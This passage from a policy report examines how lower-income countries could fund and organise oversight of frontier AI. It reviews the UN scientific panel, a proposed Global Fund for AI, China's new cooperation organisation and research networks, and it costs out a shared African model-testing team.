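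One of Dias's interviewees said that the companies in the Global South that pay for AI assessments are mainly those with international clients, and that they do so because of foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. This supports the view that demand matters most. Since the demand here came from a law, legislation may give regulators the legal power they need and also create work for auditors.

A funder's conditions work less well on frontier developers. Suppose a Kenyan charity gets $2 million to build a health chatbot on an American model. The funder can make the charity publish how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice, but it has no contract with the developer and can't require it to share its own tests. The Gates Foundation has more say over Anthropic, because the two are partners in a $200 million agreement, announced in May 2026, for health, education and economic programmes in poorer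 countries. The foundation could ask for independent testing of the model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that the resulting services will depend on one company's model and be judged by that company's tests.

### What the United Nations offers

On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to appoint the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. The journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of Canada co-chair the panel.

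The panel's task is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, which could save a small ministry a lot of reading. But it has no mandate to test models, so it depends on others to run the tests. For most African languages, it will have little to summarise until somebody funds the research.

The panel's report was on the agenda for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. Estonia and El Salvador chair the dialogue and are to write a non-binding summary afterwards. The next session is due in New York. The South Centre wants the third held in the Global South, partly because visas and travel keep many people away from Geneva and New York. Officials who attend can compare problems and agree on demands, but they gain no right to information from developers.

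The largest sum under discussion is $3 billion for a Global Fund for AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the money in New Delhi in February 2026, to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and related needs in developing countries. Contributions would be voluntary. Dias describes the UN as already launching the fund, while the South Centre still called it a proposal in May.

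If the fund raised the full $3 billion and divided it equally among the 118 countries that belong to none of the seven initiatives, each would get about $25 million. At the South Centre's low-end estimate of building costs in Asia and the Pacific, $25 million would build four or five megawatts of data centre capacity, with nothing left to run it. The same money could pay a small team of evaluators for many years. The benefit to regulators would therefore depend on whether the fund's rules reserve a share for oversight, as Dias recommends.

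### The new organisation in Shanghai

China has started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries.

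*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam attended a second signing on 31 July. The organisation was still being set up in November. By then it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

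China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the launch and said that every nation needs a say in how AI is governed. China says the organisation will focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's reports give no budget and do not mention any right for members to examine Chinese models.

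Such a right would make membership much more valuable to a regulator. Anyone can already test China's open-weight models after release, so Pakistan doesn't need a treaty for that. If the organisation let Pakistani testers examine a model before release, or obliged Chinese developers to report serious incidents to every member, it would offer something no lower-income country is known to get from American companies. It has not yet announced a programme, so for now its members have a forum and a promise of training.

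### Research networks and regional bodies

Five organisations founded the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi in February 2026: Digital Futures Lab and a centre at IIT Madras, both in India; ITS Rio in Brazil; the Global Center on AI Governance; and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon and that civil society groups could fill part of the gap.

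The network announced five projects for its first year:

- tests of models in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, to improve incident records
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on jobs
- an assessment of how well AI tools serve doctors and other health workers

The buying guidelines may be the most useful to a weak regulator, because a government can set conditions on what it buys even where it has no power to legislate. The classification could make it easier to identify, in an incident database, cases that now look like ordinary domestic violence. But the network can't compel anyone to answer its questions, and Digital Watch's summary of the launch mentions no budget. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned at the same event that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate.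 Without coordination, the same few specialists could spend much of their time attending each network's meetings.

African governments have made large plans, mostly for adopting AI. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy covers all 55 member states. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* describes a planned $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard say is for infrastructure, talent and AI businesses. For oversight, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an African AI safety institute, a yearly forum at African Union level, and an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* quotes a senior British official who hoped the hub would become a centre of gravity for African-led research.

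Southeast Asia already has some support to build on. ASEAN members have agreed on a voluntary guide to AI governance, with a template for assessing risks. Singapore has run red-teaming exercises for the region, and in 2025 it paired 17 organisations that were deploying AI with 16 specialist testers. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, has trained Indonesian officials in courses of two and four days. These courses may help officials ask better questions of companies such as xAI, but they are too short to train them as evaluators.

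Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise, writing in Diplomatic Courier in April 2026, argues that regional bodies such as ASEAN are better placed than global forums to build trust and reduce the cost of complying with different rules. Tomar wants them to focus more on creating markets than on imposing constraints. A company may well prefer one set of rules to ten, so a region could offer common rules in return for information.

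Free tools are the support researchers can use right away. The UK AI Security Institute, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Anthropic all publish software that automates parts of a test. Cohere's research arm worked with people in 119 countries on a project that includes test material in 101 languages. A university in Kampala could download the software and test material today, but it would still need to pay native speakers to check the answers.

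| Programme | Who takes part | Stage reached | What a regulator could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Appointed in February 2026 | Summaries of research |
| Global Fund for AI | Potentially all UN members | Proposal for $3 billion, as of May 2026 | Money for skills, data and computing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Still being set up in November 2026 | Training and a forum |
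| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Research and civil society groups | Five projects announced | Tests and buying guidelines |
| ASEAN guide | ASEAN members | Published, voluntary | A template for assessing risks |

### A shared regional evaluation team

Few African states could afford a good testing body alone, so Wiaterek and colleagues propose sharing one. Their plan starts with the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated in 2025. The council would first gather African experts into a temporary working group to agree on a regional position. It would then create a permanent task force to check whether models in use meet safety standards, study local risks and help countries build their own teams.

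They argue that this would be quicker and cheaper than waiting for each country. Recommended timetables for building national AI governance run from 12 months to 24 or more. They do not give a budget or say who would enforce the team's findings. A hypothetical version with 20 member states shows what both might involve. The team tests five models a year in 20 languages. Native speakers check 10,000 answers for each model in each language, at two minutes an answer and $10 an hour.

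| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 25 staff at an average of $80,000 | $2.0 million |
| Native speakers to check one million answers | $0.3 million |
| Rented computing power | $0.8 million |
| Lawyers, offices, travel and model fees | $0.9 million |
| Total | $4.0 million |

An equal share would be $200,000 per country. If the team instead cost $10 million, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's average for a safety institute, the share would be $500,000. At the lower cost, members could instead pay according to income. Five larger economies might pay $500,000 each and the other fifteen $100,000 each, although the five would probably expect the team to test their languages first.

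Sharing the work saves money because twenty separate agencies would otherwise each need somebody who can write a test, run it and recognise a strange result. The only cost it doesn't reduce is that of native speakers, since a Hausa speaker cannot check answers in Shona. Hiring is also a risk, because filling 25 well-paid jobs could empty the university groups that now do most of this research.

Without new powers, the team could download open-weight models and test other released models through an API, though a developer could close its account for sending dangerous requests. It could also ask developers for documents they had already written for the EU, and for any tests in African languages. The Seoul pledge lets companies share sensitive results with "trusted actors", and a developer worried about leaks might find it easier to trust one team under one secrecy agreement than 20 ministries.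 But developers could refuse these requests unless a law required them to comply.

In the malaria case, the team might ask the chatbot 500 questions about doses in the father's language and find 20 dangerous answers, or 4 percent. It would send the developer the questions and answers, ask for a fix within 30 days and then test again. If nothing had changed, it could publish the result. Any further enforcement would have to come from the member states, whose agencies could fine the company or block the app where national law allows. Health ministries could also refuse to buy the product. They need no power over the developer to do this, but it achieves little if the app is free and parents use it at home.

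The EU's AI Office can enforce its findings because member states have given the EU power to make law that binds companies directly. Twenty African states could give their team similar powers only through a treaty. It would be quicker for each country to pass the same short law, requiring large developers to name a local representative and answer the team's questions, and leave enforcement to national agencies. Twenty parliaments would still have to pass that law, and Kenya and Nigeria have yet to pass their own AI bills.

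A developer could also divide the group, for example by offering one member a data centre shortly before a vote on blocking the developer's app. Members could make this harder by agreeing that a published failure automatically suspends government purchases. They could also require any country that makes an exception to explain it publicly, though a country that wants the data centre badly enough will still make one.

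The choice of host would also matter. Wiaterek and colleagues expect the Africa AI Council to concentrate on innovation and avoid regulation-heavy positions. A testing team inside such a council might find it awkward to criticise a company the council was trying to attract. They suggest building on existing research groups such as the ILINA Program, which would give the team more distance from efforts to attract companies but less access to ministers.

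### Who pays can decide who gets tested

Donors could easily fund a team of this size, since one percent of the proposed Global Fund for AI would run it for more than seven years. But every engagement in Eticas's record depended on funding from a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme, and any of these funders could stop paying. If donors paid three-quarters of the $4 million and then withdrew, the remaining $1 million would cover about twelve salaries and no testing. It would be safer to spend donors' money on things that last, such as sets of questions in new languages, and members' money on salaries.

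At a meeting summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said Africa should not want AI systems that create dependency instead of building capacity, or that take African data while most of the value goes elsewhere. Support for oversight can also create dependency. A team that relies on a foreign institute's software, a foreign company's free credits and a foreign government's grant may test what those three consider important, which could mean testing models on biological weapons before malaria doses.

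Support from a great power also creates a conflict of interest, because the companies under test are based there. A team that depended on Shanghai would face an awkward decision if it found a serious fault in a Chinese model, as would a team that depended on Washington if it found one in an American model. Britain has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so its money is not neutral either. It would help to mix funding sources and to require the team to publish every result, whichever company it concerns. That rule would need an exception for details that would help an attacker, and someone independent of the funders would have to decide when the exception applies.

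### Should poor states spend their money elsewhere first?

A $200,000 share of the team's cost would pay for 50 nurses in a country where a nurse earns $4,000 a year. Dias calls it natural that the least developed countries put hunger and violence ahead of testing AI. The objection is persuasive where few people use the technology, because a government has little reason to hire people to examine chatbots that most of its citizens can't use. By Dias's figures, only 38 percent of Africans had a stable internet connection in 2024.

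Dias also points out that AI has helped hate speech and disinformation fuel violence in Myanmar, Ethiopia, Sudan and Syria, so spending on AI oversight and spending on peace are not entirely separate. But much of the research behind that claim concerns social media, and a team that tests frontier models would not have prevented most of that harm.

The case for spending on testing is stronger when a government is buying AI. If a ministry pays $5 million for a health chatbot, setting aside 2 percent provides $100,000 for testing, and the money comes from the AI budget rather than from funds for nurses. Dias advises countries with few resources to begin with critical uses such as health, education, energy and finance, and to check whether the organisations behind a system have sensible procedures, which is cheaper than testing the model. The poorest countries could also wait and use their neighbours'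 published results for free, provided enough of those neighbours do the testing.
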